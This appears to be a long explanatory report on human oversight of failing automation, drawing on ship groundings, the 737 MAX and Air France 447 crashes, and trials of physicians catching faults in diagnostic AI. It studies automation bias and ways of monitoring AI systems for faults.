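- At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights. Radio towers on Nantucket carry red lights that ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see.
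- At about 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship in the area to tell it that it was in an unusual place, though the call did not sound urgent.
- Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, a possible sign of shallows.

The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but took no action. The GPS showed the ship on its track, so he also told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he had not.

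The master visited the bridge repeatedly, checked the chart and the radar map, and asked his officers about the buoys. But the officers had plotted the chart positions from GPS, the radar map used GPS, and the chief officer had identified the first buoy partly by its agreement with GPS. The apparent confirmations all came from one faulty source. To find the error, the master also needed to ask each officer how he knew his answer.

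The depth sounder might have given the officers an independent check on their position, since it measures the water under the hull directly. They normally set its alarm to sound at 3 metres, but investigators found it set to 0, a setting the crew used in port to stop constant alarms. In the hour before the grounding, the ship crossed water shallow enough to have set off the alarm at its normal setting.

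The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, weaknesses in the design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. The second officer had trained on the job for three weeks, with no simulator or classroom course on the integrated bridge system and no test. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) recounts the research behind the NTSB's account, including evidence that people tend to rely on warning systems instead of checking manually. This habit was especially dangerous on this ship because the main position warning depended on the same compass and speed readings as the estimate it was checking.

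Better training would probably have helped, but a simple automatic comparison would have required less of the crew. The ship drifted by about half a mile an hour on average. If the drift was steady, an alarm triggered by a 2-mile difference between GPS and Loran-C would have warned the crew after roughly four hours, with more than a day left to correct the course. Where two independent measurements already exist in digital form, software should compare them continuously. People are more useful for evidence that the system doesn't receive, such as a lookout's report or a radio call. This division of work changes as technology improves, and researchers have already proposed automatic checks that compare camera images with satellite positions.

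### A crew that knew its GPS had failed

Recognising bad information does not guarantee a safe takeover. On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance crashed in the mountains of New Mexico during a night flight from Roswell to Ruidoso, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The military was jamming GPS in the area. *NTSB* (Ryan, 2026), an article on the preliminary report, reports that a controller told the crew they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot replied that the aircraft had lost GPS and asked for a heading. About a minute later a controller asked that the military stop the jamming, and controllers guided the aircraft towards its destination.

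Eight minutes after reporting the loss, the crew said they could see Ruidoso and would continue visually. They were about 31 miles from the airport. The controller cleared them for a visual approach, and they acknowledged it in their last radio call. The wreckage lay at about 9,950 feet. Investigators have not determined the cause, and the jamming may not have been decisive. Funk (2026) reports in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* that experts thought the pilots should have been able to land safely with ground-based navigation or by sight.

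The crew had independent help from controllers. Their briefing material had warned that GPS might be unavailable and showed that the destination's automatic weather station was out of service. Both published instrument approaches to the runway required a local air pressure reading, so without one the crew could not use either. A pilot who planned only for the loss of GPS could have counted on a ground-based approach that the rules did not allow that night.

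## Physicians overseeing a diagnostic AI that begins to fail

A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system may learn of the error weeks later or never, whereas officers whose ship runs aground learn at once that their position was wrong. Physicians can therefore work with a failing system for a long time without a clear sign of trouble. But they usually have independent evidence, because they can listen to the heart or look at the scan themselves. Researchers have recently tested how well physicians use this evidence when the AI is wrong.

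### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that grew steadily worse. The researchers call them all physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students and another 40% were residents, who practise under supervision.

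Participants first read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, recognising 97% of abnormal recordings and 89% of normal ones. They then heard four blocks of ten recordings, half of them normal. They could replay each recording as often as they liked and saw it as a graph. The researchers set the AI's answers by hand, so that it was right on nine recordings in block 1, six in block 2, five in block 3 and none in block 4. In block 4, they paired each sound with the graph of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken down.

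Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their first answers also showed how well they did unaided.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in block 1 to 58% in block 4. Accuracy without the AI showed no reliable change, so harder recordings do not explain the fall. Participants rejected many of the AI's mistakes, but from block 2 onwards they did worse with the AI than without it. In block 4, where the AI was always wrong, their final answers matched the AI's 42% of the time, though they would have made some of those mistakes alone.

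Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Anyone with the correct answers would have noticed the fault much sooner. On an even mix of normal and abnormal recordings, an AI performing as advertised would be right 93% of the time and would make four or more mistakes in only about one in 280 blocks of ten, so block 2 was already strong evidence of a fault. But Schlicker and colleagues describe no feedback after each recording, and a participant who disagreed with the AI might have been the one who misheard.

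### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make them think a case through for themselves. Here, the two groups did about equally well overall, but in block 4 those who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is better evidence that judging first brought no benefit than that it does harm.

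Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. By block 3, the group that judged first was less confident in its unaided answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not clearly drop until block 4. Participants who had read that the AI was 96% accurate may have taken each disagreement as a sign that their own hearing was at fault. This would explain why judging first failed, since people can record a sound judgement and still abandon it.

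The account is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and the researchers call it exploratory. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the AI's answer fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only on every fifth, so a drop in trust would have taken longer to detect.

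A second trial, described in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026), also found no benefit from having physicians judge first. The 70 US physicians worked through written cases with an AI and averaged 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also checked how far the physician and the AI agreed in 58 of the exchanges. When the AI had been shown the physician's three diagnoses, its own answer included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. A physician who tells the AI what they suspect may therefore mistake a repetition of their own view for a second opinion. Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, wants hospitals buying a diagnostic tool to see a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before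 being shown the other's.

The heart-sound experiment differs from a clinic in several ways. Participants had no patient and no other test results, and only 17% had used digital auscultation before. The AI declined rapidly and always in the same order, and block 4 combined two faults, so nobody can tell which produced the result. Being wrong every time on a yes-or-no question is also an odd way for an AI to fail, because anyone who realised it could get a perfect score by reversing the answers. A real fault would probably be subtler, and a tired physician with a full waiting room would be less likely to spot it.

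### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two ways to decide whether oversight has worked. Under one, the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. Under the other, they must do no worse than the person alone. The heart-sound results look like this:

| Block | AI alone | Person with AI | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the person alone? |
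|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% | No | Yes, as far as reported |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | Yes | No |

No block met both standards. A hospital that measured only whether its physicians beat the AI would count block 4 as a success, even though beating the AI gets easier as the AI gets worse. A hospital that compared its physicians only with their own unaided work would be satisfied with block 1, where they overruled the AI too often when it was right. The comparison with unaided work matters most to patients whose physician would otherwise have worked alone, while the comparison with the AI becomes important once a hospital could reasonably let the AI decide by itself.

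Whether an overseer improves on the AI alone also depends on how often the AI breaks down. Suppose an AI performs as in block 1 most of the time and as in block 4 for a share *q* of cases. The person costs 8.6 percentage points of accuracy while the AI is working and adds 58.3 points when it has failed, so the person improves the overall result only if

*q* > 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 58.3), or about 13%.

This calculation treats every error as equally serious and takes its numbers from a small experiment, so the 13% is only an illustration. But a hospital should not be running a system that is completely broken for one case in eight. If the hospital has other ways to find and switch off a broken system quickly, a physician who checks every answer adds much less, unless the physician also gets better at recognising when the AI is right.

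Other medical trials give mixed results by these standards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old model, did no worse than those without it (median scores of 76% and 74%), but they fell far short of GPT-4 alone, which scored 92%.

Results from breast screening are more encouraging. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when it points to a spot the radiologist can inspect than when it offers a conclusion, because checking a conclusion takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the laboratory finding that automating the choice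 does more harm than automating the analysis.

### Flawed advice after a 20-hour course

Training in the weaknesses of AI might make physicians better at catching its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan, in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The course covered how to evaluate an LLM's answers critically.

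Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o or ordinary reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. This kind of seeded-error test measures how well people catch mistakes planted among the items they review.

Bihorac describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse through the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited the result of an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received. They could have caught the error from either the antibodies or the missing test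 result.

Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which advice the physician had received. Scores averaged 73.3% for physicians with flawed advice available and 84.9% for those with sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases, so the gap on the other three was probably about twice the overall average.

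Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show how much it helped, only that it did not make physicians immune to flawed advice. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so part of the gap may come from the help the other physicians got from seeing the correct answer on three cases, rather than from harm done by the flawed advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have raised a different objection, that any wrong information has this effect. If they are right, the trial does not demonstrate automation bias in particular, because wrong advice from a colleague might have done as much harm.

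An earlier experiment supports them. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed 265 physicians, about half of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with written advice that was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, with no detectable difference between the two labels. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not protect them from its errors. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, compared with 42% of the other physicians.

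The objection is therefore valid against the name "automation bias", but the harm to patients is the same. A trial led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac also describes, measured clinicians' unaided accuracy, which the Pakistani trial did not. When 457 US clinicians saw systematically biased AI predictions, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below that baseline, so bad advice was worse than none. A faulty AI can also repeat one mistake across a whole hospital, while a mistaken colleague reaches fewer patients and can answer questions.

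The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If physicians follow wrong advice whether it comes from a person or a machine, teaching them to distrust machines will not help much. They need a way to tell which advice to check.

### Cues that tell physicians when to doubt

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to provide one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three cases again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw the suggestions alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

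The traffic light resembles the automatic comparison that could have saved the *Royal Majesty*, with other models in place of a second navigation system. How well it works depends on whether the models make different mistakes. In this trial, the researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. But LLMs learn from much of the same text, and if they all made the same error, the light could be green. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much the benchmark figure contributed.

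Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested similar cues separately, although on lay people. They asked 272 adults recruited online to guess whether a person earned more or less than $80,000 a year. An AI that was right 80% of the time helped four of the five groups:

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
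| The prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

To produce the figure for similar cases, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes. It sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about people in the same group. Compared with working without the AI, only this figure and the confidence score improved accuracy by more than chance would explain. Both gains were small, at fewer than two extra correct answers out of 40, but they brought average accuracy slightly above the AI's own 80%, so participants who saw either cue just met both standards of successful oversight. Showing the AI's overall accuracy did not help much, probably because that figure is the same for every prediction and cannot show which ones to doubt.

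Either cue could also mislead. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people, and the researchers had chosen four of those cases to have a misleadingly high cue. In those four cases, participants who saw either cue followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction. People who saw the similar-case figure followed these errors slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), in which several of the same researchers apply these results to physicians, describes the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, which the original results do not support.

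A figure based on past cases is also slow to reflect a new fault. If the AI began to fail this morning, its record on similar cases would still describe the system as it was last month. In the heart-sound experiment, such a figure would have stayed high through all four blocks unless someone had kept checking the AI's answers and updating the figure.

Explanations have a poor record too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review of 45 studies, found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in incorrect recommendations. In Jabbour's trial, showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used recovered little of the lost accuracy.

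### The legal risk of overriding

A physician who doubts the AI must also consider the consequences of being wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors judged simulated malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, and 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In another, the radiologist overruled an AI that had correctly reported lung cancer, and 78.7% sided with the patient.

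Only half of the jurors sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the brain bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). That share fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Bettelheim reports that learning the AI's error rates also reduced blame when the AI and the radiologist had disagreed.

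In all these cases the radiologist was wrong. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm is unlikely to face a jury, but cannot be certain at the time that the alarm is false. Another scan costs the patient money and causes worry, while dismissing the alarm could lead to a lawsuit. It is therefore safer for the physician not to override the AI's alarms, even though some are false. False alarms made up seven of the AI's ten errors in the first three blocks of the heart-sound experiment. Michael Bernstein, who led the jury research, is concerned about such "defensive medicine". The jury research used hypothetical cases, and courts have set few precedents.

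Making a judgment before seeing the AI's result may protect the physician in court, even though it has not made diagnoses more accurate. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment with two versions of a case in which a radiologist missed a bleed. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Mock jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Hospitals may therefore adopt the double reading for legal reasons, but they should not assume it also catches more of the AI's errors.

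For now, the legal risk falls mainly on those who provide the care. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says they are liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). The American Medical Association wants to spread the responsibility and has proposed separate duties for physicians, developers and health care organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Dividing the duties would fit the evidence better, because a developer or hospital can see failures that an individual physician can't.

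### Monitoring across many patients

Suppose a fault raises an AI's error rate from 7% to 12%. A physician who uses it for ten patients a week would go from an average of 0.7 errors a week to 1.2, a change too small to notice even if the physician knew the correct answers. A hospital that checked 1,000 cases would expect 70 errors without the fault, give or take about 8 by chance. With the fault, it would find about 120 and could be almost certain that something had changed.

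Without such checks, hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers then examined 38,455 hospitalisations and found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers run such checks with tools that track shifts in the patient population and in how common a disease appears to be. Software could also catch some faults in the data immediately. In block 4, for example, a program could have redrawn the graph from the sound, compared it with the one on the screen, and found that the two did not match.

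Hospitals monitoring a diagnostic AI can count false alarms more easily than missed disease, because they often confirm diagnoses late and rarely run further tests on patients whom both the AI and the physician have declared healthy. Sánchez proposes tracking how often physicians override the AI, which a hospital can know the same day. But a low rate may mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking it, and a high rate may mean that physicians are vigilant or tired of alerts. The rate is easier to interpret if physicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Hospitals could also have physicians read a regular sample of cases without the AI to see whether they now do worse with it than alone.

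## Airline crews taking over after a sensor fault

Pilots often get too many warnings, unlike physicians working with a failing AI, who may get none. One faulty sensor on an airliner can set off several alarms at once, leaving the crew to work out which to act on. Crews faced this on two Boeing 737 MAX flights that crashed in 2018 and 2019 and on an Air France Airbus that crashed in 2009, killing 574 people in total.

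None of these aircraft used AI; their automation followed fixed control rules, which always produce the same command from the same input. The official investigations are still relevant to AI because they show in detail how people take over from automation that has bad data. Flight recorders stored, often to the second, what the sensors measured, what the pilots said and how hard they pulled on the controls. Boeing had also relied on the assumption, common in AI oversight, that a trained person will notice when a machine does something wrong and correct it in time.

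### One sensor and a command that repeated

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor and mounted them higher and further forward. The FAA (2020) explains that in a few unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep.

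Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down at high angles of attack. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. Pilots can also trim the aircraft, which means tilting the same surface with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column.

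A single false reading could start a cycle:

1. A sensor on the side of the nose reports an angle of attack that is far too high.
2. MCAS responds as if the aircraft were close to a stall and tilts the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees. This takes about nine seconds.
3. The pilot trims the nose back up and releases the switch, which resets MCAS.
4. Five seconds later the sensor still reads too high, so MCAS pushes the nose down again.

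Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. If the pilot reversed only part of each movement, the remainders added up until pulling on the column could no longer hold the nose up.

The aircraft had a second sensor, and on both accident flights its reading was much lower. But Boeing had designed MCAS to use only one sensor on any given flight, as Gates reported in *FAA cautions airlines on maintenance of sensors*. The cockpit displays could warn that the sensors disagreed, but only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

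Another part of the aircraft did briefly compare the two sides. Seven seconds after the sensor failed on the Ethiopian flight, the pitch guidance disappeared from both pilots' screens because the left and right commands disagreed. Its disappearance was a useful clue, but the guidance came back eight seconds later, when the aircraft climbed past 400 feet and the comparison stopped, before the crew had time to interpret it.

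### An immediate response to a single problem

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted without cause. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations issued after the two crashes, lists four assumptions in Boeing's analysis:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
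- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would take immediate action to reduce the force on the column, for instance by trimming.
- Pilots would follow the emergency steps they had memorised.

The FAA guidance behind the third assumption also used the word "immediate" without giving a number of seconds. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This rating determined how much protection the design needed.

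Boeing checked these assumptions with pilots in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore faced one clear problem in an otherwise healthy aircraft. On the Ethiopian flight, the same sensor fault produced much more:

- The captain's control column shook for almost the whole flight, which is the warning of an approaching stall.
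- The captain's airspeed and altitude were lower than the first officer's, with alerts that they disagreed.
- A caution light came on with a message about the anti-ice system.
- A recorded voice repeatedly called out "don't sink", and the screens showed "PULL UP".
- In the last two and a half minutes, a clacker warned that the aircraft was flying too fast.

A shaking column usually means that an aircraft is too slow, and a clacker usually means that it is too fast, so the captain had two urgent warnings that called for opposite responses. Boeing had expected the moving trim wheel to reveal the fault. But the wheel also turns in ordinary flight, and the cockpit recorder had picked up the sound of it turning six times before MCAS first acted.

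The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers include all the alerts a failure can produce whenever their analysis assumes that pilots will respond promptly. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and standards for systems that tell a crew which action to take first. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had noted that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

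### Three crews with the same fault

Three crews dealt with this fault, and one landed safely. That was a Lion Air crew flying the same aircraft on the flight before the first accident. The aircraft's left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the captain's column shook from take-off to landing. The crew trimmed against several nose-down movements before they noticed the pattern. The captain then switched off electric power to the stabiliser, switched it back on and saw the problem return. He switched it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

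The crew reported some of the faults after landing but did not log the shaking control column or the emergency checklist they had used, according to the Indonesian findings reproduced by the accident archive BAAA. FlightGlobal reports that the next crew may therefore not have known what had happened. Their manuals also did not mention MCAS.

On 29 October 2018 that next crew, flying Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, had the same false reading and shaking column. The first officer asked a controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, which was a sensible way to seek independent evidence. After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. When they retracted them, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times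 in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few movements, which they only partly corrected. At the end they were pulling on the column with up to 100 pounds (45 kilograms) of force, according to Fortune (2018).

This crew effectively countered each nose-down movement but never stopped the cause. An overseer who repeatedly corrects an AI system's output could likewise leave the cause in place and appear successful until one correction is not enough.

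The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives a fuller record of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The times below are measured from the left sensor's failure, just after lift-off. A lower stabiliser setting pushes the nose further down, and the setting at take-off was 5.6.

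| Minutes and seconds | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Left sensor starts to give false readings, soon reaching 74.5 degrees against about 15 on the right; captain's column starts shaking | 5.6 |
| 0:12 and 0:17 | Captain tries to engage the autopilot, which disconnects each time | 5.6 |
| 0:39 | Autopilot engages, then lowers the nose to reach a falsely high minimum speed | 4.6 |
| 1:01 | Captain orders the flaps up | 4.6 |
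| 1:12 | Autopilot disconnects | 4.6 |
| 1:16 | MCAS acts for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 1:30 | Captain trims up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:38 | MCAS acts again; captain trims up for 9 seconds from 1:44 | 2.3 |
| 1:54 | Crew cut electric power to the stabiliser at the first officer's suggestion | 2.3 |
| 2:37 | Overspeed warning starts | 2.3 |
| 3:03 | First officer tries to trim by hand, and finds it "not working" | 2.3 |
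| 4:10 | Captain identifies the left sensor from the caution message | 2.3 |
| 4:27 | With electric power restored, crew trim up twice for a moment and try the autopilot | 2.3 |
| 4:37 | MCAS acts for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 5:00 | Recordings end in a steep dive | |

The crew cut the power 38 seconds after MCAS first acted. This was slower than the "immediate" response in Boeing's analysis but faster than the student pilots' average in the spoofing experiment. The captain also found the source of the fault in flight, but by then the aircraft had been out of trim for almost three minutes. Diagnosis would have helped much more before the crew raised the flaps, because MCAS could not act while they were down.

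### Why switching MCAS off was not enough

After the crew used the cutout switches, MCAS issued a third nose-down command at 1:59, but the stabiliser did not move. However, the switches did not return the stabiliser from its unsafe position to where it had been, and they also disabled the pilots' electric trim, which was the easiest way to correct it.

The captain had fully reversed the second MCAS movement but only a small part of the first. The second movement lasted about 7 seconds and covered about 1.9 units on the stabiliser scale, and the captain took 9 seconds to reverse it. At that rate, returning the stabiliser from 2.3 to its earlier setting of 4.6 would have taken roughly 11 more seconds. It was therefore very important to trim the aircraft before cutting the power.

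Without electric trim, the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms) for two and a half minutes. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. They could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, which the first officer could not easily do while helping the captain pull.

High speed made the wheel harder to turn, and the engines stayed close to take-off power. The false reading contributed to this too, because it made the left and right airspeed values differ, and the flight computer stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The crew received no explicit alert, and the only sign was that the word "ARM" on the display did not change. The captain could still have reduced power by hand, but a stall warning from the control column gives a pilot a strong reason not to.

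When the crew restored electric power, both they and MCAS could trim the aircraft again. Holding the trim switch would have kept MCAS from acting, but they only pressed it twice, briefly, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. The earlier Lion Air captain had also switched the power back on and seen the fault return. That crew came to no harm, but the Ethiopian aircraft was already badly out of trim and flying above its speed limit.

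Designers of any off switch should therefore consider what state it leaves the system in. For example, an AI agent stopped halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than before it started.

### The dispute over the crews

Investigators disagree about the extent to which better flying could have prevented the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report blamed only Boeing, and French and US investigators objected, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures in place at the time, as Aviation Week reports in *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. When the Ethiopian bureau left the US comments out of its final report, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

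Some evidence supports the critics. The crew left the engines near take-off power, which SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* links to the growing difficulty of holding the nose up. They also restored electric power, although the FAA had ordered pilots after the Lion Air crash to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. The NTSB pointed out that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator four months before the Ethiopian crash. It also said that the sensor vane had broken off after hitting a foreign object, most likely a bird, and that Ethiopia had left out the evidence for this.

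The crew followed Boeing's procedures when they cut the power but not when they restored it. Early reports were more favourable to them, and Aviation Today (2019) wrote that they could not regain control despite following the procedures. A better defence is that they had little preparation. According to Aviation Week, regulators had required airlines to pass on Boeing's written instructions but not to give formal training. Reading that the switches should stay off is very different from leaving them off while the column shakes, the clacker sounds and both pilots are tiring.

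Indonesia's investigators found nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, with Boeing as the catalyst, according to Molloy (2019) in *Lion Air Flight 610*. One was a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Another was the crew's handling of the many alerts and repeated MCAS commands. The investigators attributed this partly to the difficulty of the situation and partly to weaknesses in manual flying, checklists and communication that instructors had already noticed in training.

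The NTSB is probably right that a well-managed response, especially in the first two minutes, would have saved the Ethiopian flight. But a designer has to ask how often ordinary crews will manage that response, and two of the three crews did not. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing at first defended the design because pilots could disable MCAS with an established procedure. After the first crash, the FAA similarly concluded from the one safe landing that an average crew with no prior awareness could deal with the failure. That landing was weak evidence, particularly since the next crew in the same aircraft had failed.

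### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, and the measured speeds stopped agreeing. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, found that the autopilot then disconnected and the flight controls switched to a degraded mode called alternate law. In normal law, the computers stop a pilot from pulling the aircraft into a stall, but in alternate law that protection is incomplete.

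The autopilot correctly disconnected when it received bad data, because it needs a reliable airspeed to fly safely. The aircraft was still sound. Pilots can get through a temporary loss of airspeed readings by setting a nose angle and engine power known to keep the aircraft flying safely. However, the captain had left the cockpit, and the two copilots had to take over without warning. Their control inputs, which the BEA called inappropriate, destabilised the flight path. The nose went up, and the aircraft lost speed and stalled.

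Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but a crew will do this only if they realise they have stalled. According to *Final AF 447 crash report reiterates speed sensor problems* (Karp, 2012), the pilots did not understand the rapidly worsening situation or properly identify the stall. The aircraft fell from its cruising height into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes (AeroSafety World, 2012), at an average of almost 8,000 feet a minute. The altimeter did not depend on the iced probes as the airspeed reading did, so the crew had evidence that the aircraft was falling fast. This evidence gave them level 1 situation awareness, but they lacked level 2 because they did not understand what was happening to the aircraft.

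The NTSB compares this flight with the two MAX crashes and cites the BEA's conclusion that a succession of failure messages kept the crew from quickly diagnosing the blocked probes or finding the right procedure. Each message described a consequence of the fault, but the crew needed to know that the airspeed readings were unreliable and what to do next. The BEA asked Europe's aviation regulator to study a dedicated warning for such cases and found the response only partly acceptable.

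### Keeping control and giving it up

MCAS continued to control the stabiliser using bad data, so the 737 MAX crews had to fight the automation. On the Air France Airbus, the autopilot disconnected when its data became unreliable, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft without understanding the situation. Requiring automation to disconnect when its sensors disagree would have prevented the MAX crashes, but it would not have helped the Air France crew, whose autopilot already did this.

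The crews also had different amounts of height and time in which to recover. The Ethiopian aircraft was only about 1,500 feet above the airfield when the crew cut the power, so they had little height to trade for speed or control. The Air France crew started at 35,000 feet with no obstacle nearby. They had minutes to recover if they understood the problem early, but their first inputs used up much of that margin.

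A safer handover would first keep the aircraft steady. If the Airbus had held its last nose angle and engine power for half a minute while warning the crew that all airspeed readings were suspect, the crew would have taken over a stable aircraft with one clear problem. PX4's drone failsafes include a hover for the same purpose. Such a pause would require sensors unaffected by the fault, and it would work only if the aircraft was in a safe attitude when the fault began.

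### How Boeing moved the pilot's place in the loop

The original MCAS made the pilot part of the safety system. If a sensor failed, the crew had to notice, correct the trim and cut power to the trim motor in time. After the second crash, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew performed an emergency procedure if the stabiliser system failed in any foreseeable way. This matches Bainbridge's advice on failures that unfold too fast for people.

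| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One sensor | Two sensors; switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could act again five seconds after the pilot trimmed | Acts once until the angle of attack returns to normal |
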